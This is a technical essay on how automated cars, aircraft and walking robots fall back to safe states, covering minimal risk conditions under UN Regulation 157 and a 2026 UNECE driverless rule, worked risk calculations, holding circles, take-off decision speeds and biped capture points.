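A car that brakes in time and hits nothing has passed every test described so far. On a public road, though, traffic then comes up behind the stopped car, which may have to stay where it is for an hour.

The car may also have to stop while something in it is broken. Fraichard distinguishes collisions caused by failed hardware or software, by a misread scene and by a wrong decision, and his work on inevitable collision states addresses only wrong decisions. A road vehicle's fallback has to cope with the other causes too. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from Britain's national standards body, lists reasons for abandoning a trip that include mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated driving system and a driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over. Another reason is that the car leaves its *operational design domain*,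 the roads and conditions it was designed for, as it might when fog comes down.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, cites the definition of a minimal risk condition in J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineers' association SAE International. It is a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle, after performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

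That definition doesn't specify a place or mention stopping. Neither did BSI's January 2020 wording, which described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. In June 2020 BSI changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car crawling at 30 km/h could satisfy the earlier wording, but under the later one it could crawl only to reach a place to stop. In another respect the later wording is less strict, because a designer has to show that the risk is reduced, not that it is as low as possible. SAE's own definition may have changed too. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists "SAE J3016-2026" on a UN working group's agenda for December 2026.

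In practice, a car in trouble has four options: stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the road, or continue at reduced speed until one of the others becomes available. According to iTeh Standards' (2024) summary, ISO 23793-1 divides stopping manoeuvres into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops, and gives control strategies and tests for only the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

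The difference between a straight stop and an in-lane stop matters. If a straight stop means braking without steering, as the name suggests, a car doing 110 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared travels 117 metres before stopping. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane will by then have curved nearly 7 metres away from the car's path, which is almost two lane widths. To stop in its lane, the car needs working steering and some knowledge of where the lane is. To stop on the shoulder, it also needs a view of what is coming from behind. Leaving the road may take several minutes of ordinary driving. A damaged car is therefore least able to reach the places where it is safest to stop.

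*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a system with a minor fault can aim for a safer condition than one that has lost nearly all its functions. For example, a car with a failed rear radar might still stop within its lane, while a car with a degraded front camera might reach the next exit.

A hierarchy doesn't settle how good a car's best option has to be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds J3016 ambiguous on this point. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The *expected* minimal risk condition takes account of the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system. According to the Center, J3016 defines "minimal risk condition"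 as the attainable one, but people often use the term for the expected one, as J3016 itself sometimes does.

Suppose a car has no software for changing lanes, and the road has an empty hard shoulder. If the car's camera fails and it stops in the middle lane, it has reached its attainable condition but not the expected one, because a better driving system in the same car would have used the shoulder. Under the attainable reading, a manufacturer can meet the standard by building a less capable system. A designer who claims that a car "always reaches a minimal risk condition" should therefore say which of the two they mean.

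### UN Regulation 157: a car with a driver to wake up

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns the idea into binding rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself while a person stays in the driver's seat, able to take over. UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, where governments negotiate vehicle standards. The regulation applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

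When the system can't continue, events follow this order:

1. The car asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It carries on driving and may slow down, but it doesn't stop unless the situation requires it.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
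4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car must not move again without manual input.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking, a total of 524 metres in 19 seconds. When the need for a handover is known in advance, such as at the end of a motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never reacts.

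The 10 seconds of continued driving also apply after many faults. A single failed sensor doesn't count as a severe failure unless something else also affects safe operation. The regulation thus often lets a car with a degraded sensor keep driving, on the assumption that a few more seconds of impaired driving are less dangerous than stopping abruptly when the driver might have taken over.

The stopping places listed in the regulation are an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The car must choose the place that gives "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". Those circumstances explicitly include system failures, so this requirement is close to the attainable reading. But the regulation also sets a minimum capability for higher speeds. Its original version allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h,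 and the version in force since January 2023 allows higher speeds only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A manufacturer can therefore sell a system that always stops in its own lane only if the system is limited to 60 km/h.

### Braking first can lose the shoulder

The regulation specifies how a car moving to a slower lane or the shoulder has to account for traffic from behind. The lane change should not force an approaching vehicle to brake at more than 3.7 metres per second squared. It must also leave a gap that the car itself would cover in half a second. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the car has to assume that one is just beyond their range. In an ordinary lane on a road with a 130 km/h limit, the assumed vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h. This model is conservative, but less so than a growing disc, because it assumes that the other driver will brake.

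Let $\Delta v$ be the speed difference between the two vehicles and $v$ the speed of the car changing lanes. If the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car crosses the line, one of the delays that the regulation specifies, the distance required is

$$d = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2 \times 3.7} + 0.5\,v$$

At 110 km/h the car needs 47 metres of clear lane behind it to change lanes. The regulation forbids a lane change in the first 3 seconds of the stopping manoeuvre, except in cases such as a hard shoulder that is about to end. If the car spends those 3 seconds braking at 4 metres per second squared, it slows to 67 km/h, and the distance it needs rises to 110 metres. If its rear sensors reach only 80 metres, it can no longer change lanes, although it could have done so safely before it braked.

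A hard shoulder directly beside the car is easier to enter, because the regulation assumes that anything already on it is travelling at no more than 80 km/h. At 67 km/h, the car needs a gap of only about 13 metres. From the middle lane, however, it must first cross an ordinary lane. A fallback that begins by braking as hard as is allowed can therefore end in the worst place on the list, and a monitor that simulates only the braking would not detect this. The car can avoid this by holding its speed until the lane change is complete, unless something ahead requires braking.

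The final rule, that the car must stay where it has stopped, is sensible on the roads the regulation covers because they have no level crossings and a person on board can drive away once awake. A robotaxi in a city may encounter level crossings and may have nobody on board who can drive. Even on a motorway, the rule has a drawback, because the system can no longer make way for an ambulance once the manoeuvre has ended and the system is off. While active, it has to respond to emergency vehicles, and it may leave its lane to form a corridor for them where national rules or local practice require one.

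### The 2026 regulation: no driver, and no prescribed place to stop

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it isn't law yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will enter into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

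The new regulation works quite differently from Regulation 157. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles on all kinds of road, and no list of braking rates and waiting times could fit them all. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. UN News (2026) adds that auditors will check the safety management system, and that the manufacturer must show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

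The regulation also uses the term *mitigated* risk condition instead of minimal risk condition, which is more accurate for a stop on a busy road. It specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains. Under the guidance proposed there, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot, so all four options are still available. The guidance is unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

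SAE objected to a passage in the draft guidance that suggested some systems could meet a lower standard than others. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE wanted the passage to say that every system, with or without a person on board to take over, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This wording would be close to the expected reading, although "aim to" is a loose requirement.

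The reporting duties are weaker than this aim. Manufacturers will have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a required mitigated risk condition. But SAE pointed out in another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text requires no such report if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a railway track would count as a successful fallback under this heading, unless another reporting duty covered it. To find out whether stopped cars are safe, a regulator would have to ask for the location and duration of every stop.

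The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU and applies alongside this rule. The United States belongs to a separate agreement, for which UNECE's working party drafted a parallel text. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on that draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which makes clear that each country decides whether to incorporate the result.

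### When the stop is the problem

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi was in a collision, stopped, and then dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Pulling over failed the first of the three conditions on a fallback, that the machine can still reach the end state safely. The roadside may well have been a harmless place to stand, and the car could have stayed where it was, but it could not get to the roadside without hurting someone.

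Ranking the shoulder above the lane as a place to stop misses this danger because the ranking compares only end states. The monitor in a Simplex system would also have checked the path, but it could have rejected that path only if its model of the scene included a person under or against the car, areas that many sensors don't cover. Designers therefore have good reason to treat any movement after a contact as not yet shown to be safe until a person has looked around and under the car.

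Under Regulation 157, a car that has been in a collision must respond as national traffic law requires, for example by stopping, and ask the driver to take over. The regulation bans the car from moving off again after a stop that ends a minimum risk manoeuvre, but after emergency braking the system stays active and may drive off by itself. This is right for a car that braked for a deer and missed it. For a car without a driver, the ban should cover any stop that follows an impact.

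Waymo's cars illustrate a failure of the second condition, that the end state is harmless. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of them stalled in traffic. A car stopped in a lane is tolerable if other vehicles can get round it, and an analysis of one car will usually find that they can, but several stopped cars may block the street. If two cars stop on the same stretch of a street with two lanes in their direction, each in a random lane, there is a 50 per cent chance that they block both lanes. With three cars, the chance is 75 per cent. A blocked street is less serious than a collision unless a fire engine needs to use it. Camera faults rarely occur in two cars at once, but a power cut affects every car in the area at the same moment, so a fleet operator has to assess the fallback for the whole fleet.

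The Waymo car that reportedly stopped on the light-rail tracks in Phoenix also failed the second condition, regardless of why it stopped. The Waymo car that stopped short of the tracks two months later probably met all three conditions.

A car can avoid stopping on railway tracks if its fallback can choose how hard to brake. Suppose a car 5 metres long is travelling at 50 km/h towards a 10-metre zone made up of the tracks and their safety margin. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 24 metres to stop, so if a fault occurs when its front is between 24 and 9 metres from the zone, it stops at least partly inside. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes only 12 metres, so the car can stop short of the zone from any greater distance. Between 12 and 9 metres, both rates leave it in the zone. If it brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, however, it travels 32 metres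 and clears the far side by at least 5 metres, provided the road there is free. With these three rates the fallback always has an acceptable place to stop, whereas a single fixed rate leaves a 15-metre stretch of road where any fault would make the car stop in the zone.

### In the lane or on to a refuge

Whether a car should stop at once or drive on depends on how dangerous each place is per second and how long the car will spend there. Collision counts alone don't show how dangerous a place is per second, because they leave out how long vehicles were stopped there. Suppose, with invented figures, that vehicles on a motorway network spend 100,000 hours a year stopped on the hard shoulder and are hit 40 times, and spend 1,000 hours stopped in live lanes and are hit 20 times. The rates are one collision per 2,500 hours on the shoulder and one per 50 hours in a live lane, so a live lane is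 50 times as dangerous per hour. A figure for the shoulder also may or may not include people who were hit after getting out, or vehicles that didn't quite fit and stood partly in the lane, as Regulation 157 allows.

With rates of this kind, the comparison is simple. Let $r_d$ be the risk of a collision per second while the car drives with its fault, $t_d$ the time it needs to reach the stopping place, $r_s$ the risk per second of standing there, and $T$ the time until somebody recovers the car. As long as the risks are small, the total is

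$$R = r_d\,t_d + r_s\,T$$

Suppose the range of a car's front sensor has fallen to 40 metres. The car must be able to stop within that distance. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to 16 metres per second (58 km/h). At that speed, it is 12 seconds from the start of a hard shoulder, 90 seconds from a refuge (a lay-by set back from the traffic) and 5 minutes from an exit with a car park.

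The risks in this example are illustrative. The expected number of collisions per million seconds is 5 while driving with the bad sensor, 1 while stopped in a live lane, 0.1 on the shoulder, 0.01 in the refuge and 0.001 in the car park. The table gives the expected number of collisions if the same fault happened 100,000 times.

| Where the car stops | Recovery after 1 minute | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
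|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane, at once | 6 | 180 | 720 |
| Hard shoulder, 12 s away | 7 | 24 | 78 |
| Refuge, 90 s away | 45 | 47 | 52 |
| Car park, 5 min away | 150 | 150 | 151 |

The best option is different in each column. Stopping in the lane is slightly better than the alternatives when somebody will move the car within a minute. This is roughly the intended outcome under Regulation 157, where the alarm wakes the driver. For a half-hour wait the shoulder is much better, and for a two-hour wait the refuge is better still. The car park is never the best option, because with these figures 5 minutes of impaired driving adds more risk than the slightly safer stopping place removes.

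If the road has no shoulder, as on a long bridge, the car has to choose between its lane and the refuge. Driving on is then better whenever

$$T > \frac{r_d\,t_d}{r_{lane} - r_{refuge}} = \frac{5 \times 90}{1 - 0.01} \approx 455 \text{ seconds}$$

So if recovery will take longer than about seven and a half minutes, the car should continue to the refuge. A driverless car usually has to wait for someone to reach it, so its operator's response time is part of the safety calculation.

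The least reliable input is $r_d$. If driving with the bad sensor is ten times as dangerous as assumed, the limit rises from seven and a half minutes to 76 minutes, and the car should stop in its lane for a half-hour wait. A car may have trouble telling these cases apart, because a sensor that misses objects doesn't report the ones it has missed. Designers can measure the effect of common faults in advance, such as by blocking part of a sensor on a test track, and make the car stop immediately for any fault they haven't measured.

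The formula also leaves out the risk during the stop itself, before drivers behind have noticed, and it counts a scrape in the refuge the same as a lorry hitting a stationary car at 90 km/h. Both omissions bias the formula towards stopping in the lane. A fuller version would add a one-off risk for each manoeuvre, including the lane change, and weight collisions by severity.

The risk depends on how often vehicles stop as well as where. According to DGITM's *Enjeux de la fixation d'objectifs de sécurité pour les transports routiers automatisés* (2023), a consultation paper from the French transport ministry, the EU regulation mentions an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different one. If one in 50 of the collisions in the table is fatal and each stop lasts half an hour, 100,000 stops in a live lane would cause 3.6 deaths. A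 fleet that made one such stop every 360 hours would reach the limit from these stops alone. If it always stopped on the shoulder instead, it would reach the limit at one stop every 48 hours.

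## Machines that must keep moving: aircraft and walking robots

A fixed-wing aeroplane needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so it cannot stop in flight. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over. For such machines, the invariant set at the end of the fallback has to be a movement they can keep repeating without hitting anything.

### Ending every plan in a circle

In *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, Schouwenaars, How and Feron (2004) plan paths for an unmanned aircraft that has information about obstacles only within a certain distance. The aircraft makes a new plan every second. Each plan must end in a circle to the left or right that touches no obstacle and lies entirely inside the known area.

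Once the aircraft has found a first plan of this kind, it always has one in reserve, as with the stored commands of Mehmood and colleagues. If the computer doesn't find a better plan in time, the aircraft flies the rest of the old one and keeps circling.

Schouwenaars and colleagues simulated an aircraft that flies at 2 to 4 metres per second, sees 30 metres and plans 6 seconds ahead. At full speed, its tightest circle has a radius of 7.6 metres. The direct route to its goal is a corridor, which it flies through in 28 seconds when the far end is open. When the far end is closed, the aircraft without the circle rule flies into the dead end, has too little room to turn, and crashes. With the rule, it avoids the dead end and reaches the goal by another route in 33 seconds. When the researchers widened the dead end enough to fit a circle, the aircraft flew in and circled safely but got no nearer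 its goal. The rule guarantees only safety, so another part of the software has to find the way out.

The planner checks only eight points on each circle. On the largest circle these points are 5.8 metres apart, so the planner would need more of them to avoid missing narrower obstacles, which could fit between two points. The planner enlarges every obstacle, by 2.5 metres for this aircraft, so that the corner of a wide one cannot poke into the circle undetected between two points.

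### How much room the circle needs

An aircraft turns by banking, which tilts the lift of its wings to one side. The vertical part of the lift has to carry the weight, and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round. For speed $v$, bank angle $\varphi$ and gravity $g$, this gives a radius of

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second with 30 degrees of bank has a turning radius of about 110 metres, so it needs a clear circle about 220 metres across. At a given bank angle, the radius grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. An airliner circling at 120 metres per second with 25 degrees of bank needs a clear circle more than 6 kilometres across.

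Banking more steeply makes the circle smaller. At 60 degrees the radius falls to 37 metres, but the wings must then produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight, which raises its minimum flying speed by 41 per cent. An aircraft that needs 20 metres per second in level flight would need 28 in this turn, so at 25 it would stall.

The circle extends 110 metres ahead of the aircraft and 220 metres to one side, plus the distance the aircraft covers while rolling into the turn. A sensor that covers only the area straight ahead therefore cannot establish that the circle is clear. The aircraft cannot circle in a canyon less than 220 metres wide, so it may enter one only if it has already planned a path to a clear circle beyond the far end.

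### Wind, slopes and other aircraft

Schouwenaars and colleagues assume that nothing disturbs the aircraft, but wind can invalidate the guarantee. An aircraft that holds a constant bank flies a circle relative to the air, and the wind carries that circle along with it. For example, an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second might complete a lap in 28 seconds. In a wind of 10 metres per second, it would end each lap about 280 metres downwind of where it began, so a loop that was clear on the first lap may run into a hillside on the second.

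The pilot or autopilot can correct for this by banking more steeply where the wind is behind the aircraft. There the aircraft crosses the ground at 35 metres per second, compared with 25 in still air. If its bank angle is limited to 30 degrees, the smallest circle it can hold over the ground has a radius of $35^2/(g\tan 30°)$, or 216 metres, almost double the still-air radius. The aircraft cannot hold any circle over the ground if the wind is faster than its airspeed.

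Slopes cause a different problem, which Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, studied in the Swiss Alps. European rules keep small drones within 120 metres of the nearest ground, and the researchers also wanted a margin of at least 50 metres. The aircraft therefore has to stay in a layer of air 70 metres thick that follows the mountainside, while its circle is level. On an even slope, a circle of radius $R$ fits into this layer only if the slope's angle $\alpha$ satisfies

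$$\sin\alpha < \frac{70}{2R}$$

Lim and colleagues' simulated aircraft has a turning radius of 67 metres, which puts the limit at about 32 degrees. At 15 metres per second, a wind of 5 metres per second would increase the radius to 119 metres at the same bank angle and lower the limit to 17 degrees. They leave wind out of their planning and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Their program works out in advance every place on the map where a circle fits. To save time, it checks the whole disc instead of only the rim, so its only errors are false alarms, such as rejecting a circle because of a small peak in the middle. Circles fitted over 77, 79 and 73 per cent of three Alpine areas. The operator picks a permitted place, and the program finds a path from the present circle to the new one. In 50 attempts per area, it always found a path within 30 seconds, about the time of one lap, and the aircraft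 can keep circling until the path is ready.

In the most rugged area, the Gotthard Pass, the path crosses ground where the aircraft has no room to circle. The path is safe because it leads to a collision-free circle, but an aircraft that has to abandon it halfway cannot start circling there. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) therefore adds a second mode for emergencies, which plans a path from a single state to a circle. Other designers store a library of escape manoeuvres in advance.

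Lim and colleagues also flew a 5.7-kilogram aircraft through a steep valley, and it stayed within both height limits. The planned path came within 0.6 metres of the upper limit, and elsewhere the aircraft strayed from its planned height by as much as 6.7 metres. It stayed within the limits because the large errors happened where the path was far from both. To guarantee this, the path would need a margin at least as large as the worst tracking error anywhere along it.

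The planner treats flying above the legal ceiling of 120 metres as a collision. The aircraft may therefore be able to escape some of the states the planner classes as inevitable collision states by climbing above that ceiling. This makes no difference in normal operation, but an emergency fallback should treat the ceiling and the terrain differently, because breaking a height rule is usually better than hitting a mountain.

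Other aircraft are harder to allow for than mountains because they move. In the 28 seconds of one lap, another aircraft at 25 metres per second can arrive from almost 700 metres away. If the designer assumes that it might fly anywhere, no circle in shared airspace is an invariant set. In practice, aircraft rely on agreements. Air traffic controllers stack waiting airliners at different heights, usually 1,000 feet apart, and drones that exchange their plans can treat each other's circles as obstacles. The guarantee then holds only if everyone keeps to the agreement, like the guarantees based on fault. Even if nothing disturbs the circle, it is safe only until the aircraft runs out of fuel.

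### Take-off: from stopping to flying

During take-off, an aeroplane reaches a speed, called V1, beyond which too little runway is left for it to stop. If an engine fails before V1, the crew brake, but if it fails after, they have to take off on the remaining engine. The crew work out V1 before each take-off.

Suppose a twin-engined airliner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared with both engines and at 1 with one, and lifts off at 78 metres per second. If an engine fails and the crew abandon the take-off, their reaction takes the equivalent of 2 seconds at the speed when the engine failed, and the aircraft then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If they continue, the aircraft needs 400 metres after lift-off to climb to 35 feet, the height the rules normally require by the end of the take-off distance. The table gives the total distance from the start of the take-off run for these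 illustrative figures.

| Speed when the engine fails | Distance if the crew stop | Distance if they continue |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m/s | 1,620 m | 2,542 m |
| 65 m/s | 1,890 m | 2,386 m |
| 70 m/s | 2,182 m | 2,217 m |
| 75 m/s | 2,494 m | 2,036 m |

If an engine fails during takeoff on a 2,400-metre runway, the crew can stop from any speed up to about 73 metres per second and can continue the takeoff from about 65. V1 can be anywhere between those speeds, because both options work there. On a 2,100-metre runway, they can stop only from speeds up to about 69 metres per second and continue only from about 73. If the engine fails at 71, they can do neither within the runway. No choice of V1 fixes this, so the aircraft must carry less load, which lets it accelerate faster and lift off at a lower speed.

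The same test applies to any machine whose fallback changes with its state. Even if each fallback is sound in its own range, the ranges must meet or overlap, or the machine will have no fallback in the states between them. The ranges also change with conditions. If a wet runway reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the crew can stop on the longer runway falls from 73 to 67 metres per second, and a V1 of 70 would be too high.

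Fixing V1 in advance also spares the pilot from estimating the remaining runway in the second after an engine fails. However, the calculation covers only the failure of one engine. If the aircraft cannot fly, stopping may be better even above V1, although nobody has shown that the runway is long enough to stop on.

### Where the foot must land

A walking robot goes through a similar change at every step. Engineers usually describe its balance with the *linear inverted pendulum*, which treats the body as a single mass at a constant height on a weightless leg. Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, use this model for Digit, a humanoid robot. If the mass is at position $x$ and height $z$ and the foot is at $u$, the mass accelerates away from the foot:

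$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - u), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z}$$

The further the body leans beyond the foot, the faster it falls. But if the body is moving towards the point above the foot at exactly the right speed, this force slows it down and it comes to rest there. The place where the foot must be for this to happen is the *capture point*:

$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot{x}}{\omega}$$

Suppose the robot walks at 0.8 metres per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground. Then $\omega$ is 3.3 per second, and the foot must land about 0.24 metres ahead of the centre of mass. If the foot lands short, the body tips over it and keeps moving forwards. If the foot lands too far ahead, the body stops before it is above the foot and falls back.

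The robot also has to step promptly. As long as the old foot stays where it is, the capture point moves away from it according to

$$\xi(t) - u = e^{\omega t}\,\big(\xi(0) - u\big)$$

so the distance doubles about every 0.21 seconds. If the centre of mass is directly above the old foot and the new foot takes 0.2 seconds to land, the capture point will by then be 47 centimetres ahead of the old foot instead of 24. If the robot simply freezes, its centre of mass will be 60 centimetres ahead of the foot after half a second, and the robot will be falling.

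Because a real foot has length, the robot can shift the point that carries its weight by pressing with its toes or heel. This lets it stop without taking another step as long as the capture point is under the sole.

### Stopping within a few steps

If the robot is too fast to stop with one step, it may still manage with two or three. A state is *N-step capturable* if the robot can come to a stop from it within $N$ steps. Let $d_N$ be the greatest distance at which the capture point may lie ahead of the foot that has just landed. For a foot with no length, steps of duration $T$ and a longest step $l$, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues give the rule

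$$d_0 = 0, \qquad d_N = e^{-\omega T}\,(l + d_{N-1})$$

With no steps left, the capture point has to be exactly under the foot. With one step left, it may be as far ahead as will put it within reach of the next footstep after it has drifted for a time $T$. For the robot above, with steps of up to 0.5 metres that take 0.4 seconds each, the rule gives these distances:

| Further steps allowed | Greatest distance to the capture point |
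|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm |
| 1 | 13.3 cm |
| 2 | 16.9 cm |
| 3 | 17.9 cm |
| Any number | 18.2 cm |

Three steps achieve 98 per cent of what an unlimited number could. In this model, a robot that can't stop within three steps can rarely stop at all, so a monitor needs to check only a few steps ahead.

Pierre-Brice Wieber, of the French research institute INRIA, proposed in 2008 to treat safe walking as a problem of viability. A robot is viable as long as at least one of its possible futures never contains a fall. Nobody can check every future of a machine with dozens of joints, but a robot that can stop in a stable position within a few steps can stay there, so it is viable. It is therefore enough to check that the robot could stop this way, even if it is going to keep walking. The possible stop serves the same purpose as the circle at the end of each flight plan, which the aircraft rarely flies.

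The simple model is usually conservative. *Stability region based analysis of walking and push recovery control* (2021) used a model of the robot's full dynamics, restricted to forward and backward motion, and found that the robot could recover by stepping from considerably more states than the one-step rule allows. But a slippery floor or a weak motor could make a real robot fall from a state that the simple model classifies as recoverable. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to the planning model.

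Walls limit how many steps the robot can take. The planner divides the free floor into overlapping rectangles and counts how many full-length steps fit before the edge. As the count falls, the capture point has to stay closer to the foot, so the robot slows down. In simulation, when Digit found a door closed that its plan had assumed was open, it slowed down by itself and then walked on the spot.

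The duration of a step matters as much as its length. If the robot in the table took 0.8 seconds per step instead of 0.4, the greatest distance would fall from 18.2 to 3.8 centimetres. Many planners nevertheless fix the duration, because varying it makes the equations nonlinear and harder to solve in time. *Adaptive step duration in biped walking* addresses this with a method that satisfies the constraints at every stage of the calculation, so the robot can use the result even if the computer has to stop early. *Dynamic Bipedal MPC with Foot-level Obstacle Avoidance and Adjustable Step Timing* (2025) found that freely timed steps made a biped significantly better at avoiding fast-moving obstacles.

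### Walking through a crowd

A robot walking in a crowd has to avoid both falling and colliding. Bohórquez, Sherikov, Wieber and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Safe navigation strategies for a biped robot walking in a crowd* that one condition covers both. If every plan ends with the capture point under the foot, and the robot touches nobody before then, it keeps its balance and is passively safe, meaning it will be at rest if anyone runs into it.

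In one study, a simulated robot based on the humanoid HRP-2 walked at 0.5 metres per second against a crowd of 8, 16 or 32 people who took no notice of it. The robot assumed that everyone would keep walking at a constant velocity, which was true in the simulation. A run failed if the robot collided with someone or could no longer find a feasible movement. When the people walked at a normal pace, between 1 and 1.5 metres per second, more than half of the runs failed whatever the settings, because the robot was too slow to get out of the way.

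The robot could still give warning. To notice everyone who might reach it within a look-ahead horizon $H$, it must see at least as far as $H$ times the sum of its speed and theirs. For a horizon of 1.8 seconds and people walking at 1.5 metres per second, this is 3.6 metres. When the robot could see far enough, it predicted every failure a full horizon in advance and raised no false alarms. With a shorter range, planning further ahead didn't help and sometimes made collisions more frequent.

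Bohórquez and colleagues then compared four strategies for a robot moving among 16 people who walked at 0.5 metres per second. In some runs, the robot allowed for errors of 0.1 metres per second in its estimates of the people's velocities. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of 100 runs that failed.

| What the robot does when it finds no safe plan | No allowance for error | With allowance |
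|---|---|---|
| Carries out its last safe plan and stops | 27% | 36% |
| The same, but postpones the stop if the way clears | 32% | 9% |
| Keeps its balance and delays any collision as long as possible | 19% | 2% |
| Delays falls and collisions alike, dealing with the nearest in time first | 21% | 13% |

The fall in three of the rows came from the robot keeping further away from people, not from any advantage of poor sensors. The people moved in the same way in both columns, but the allowance made them seem larger at a distance. With the first strategy, the allowance also made the robot stop unnecessarily, and people walked into it.

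The third strategy gives up passive safety, because the robot may be moving when someone hits it, though it is usually moving away. Without the allowance, the median speeds at contact were 0.39 metres per second for the person and 0.33 for the retreating robot, so contacts were probably gentle. According to the paper, the closing speed is never greater than if the robot had stood still. This is similar to the imitating manoeuvre, and it is a good argument against requiring the robot to stop. With the allowance, the fourth strategy had no collisions, but only because the robot fell over instead, and a falling humanoid can also hurt people.

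Ciocca, Wieber and Fraichard (2023) later proposed an alternative to passive safety for bipeds in crowds in *Time to Danger, an Alternative to Passive Safety*. Shamsah, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict where pedestrians will walk and tested it with a simulated Digit biped in *Real-time Model Predictive Control with Zonotope-Based Neural Networks for Bipedal Social Navigation*. They describe the use of walking robots among people as largely underexplored.

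Passive safety also protects a biped less than a wheeled robot, because a standing biped can lose its balance when someone bumps into it. The simulated HRP-2 has feet 24 centimetres long and a centre of mass 80 centimetres above the ground. If its weight rests on the middle of its feet, a push that sets its body moving forwards at 0.42 metres per second brings the capture point to its toes. After a harder push, the robot has to step to stay upright, and in a dense crowd somebody may be standing where its foot has to land.

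## Fallbacks that expire: fuel, batteries and orbital drift

On a map, an aircraft's holding circle looks permanent, but it lasts only until the fuel runs out.

### Why no airborne state is safe forever

To make the problem visible in a proof, a designer adds the remaining energy to the state. Let $x$ stand for position, speed and heading, and $e$ for the fuel or battery charge that is left. An aircraft that holds itself up with its own engine always needs at least some minimum power $p$, so while it is in the air

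$$\dot{e} \le -p, \qquad p > 0$$

No set of airborne states is invariant. An aircraft that starts in such a set with energy $e_0$ and uses energy at a rate of at least $p$ has at most $e_0 - pt$ left after time $t$. This bound falls below zero once $t$ exceeds $e_0/p$, so by then the aircraft has come down and left the set.

The argument needs the power draw to stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise the stored energy could keep falling without ever running out, just as a quantity that halves every hour never reaches zero.

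Many papers leave energy out. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) builds on steady flight conditions in which the aircraft "can stay indefinitely". In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026), a simulated drone's fallback ends in a hover, but the drone's state includes only its position, its pitch and their rates of change, not its battery charge. The fallback in *FastBridge* (2026), a safety filter for fast drones, also ends in a hover. The omission is harmless in these papers because they deal with avoiding obstacles over short periods, but it would be wrong to cite the hover as proof that the drone is safe indefinitely.

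Gliding uses up height instead of fuel. *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026) derives the descent angles that keep an unpowered aircraft's airspeed within bounds. The set of permitted airspeeds is then invariant, but the aircraft loses height to maintain its speed. If it sinks at 1 metre per second from 600 metres, it reaches the ground in ten minutes.

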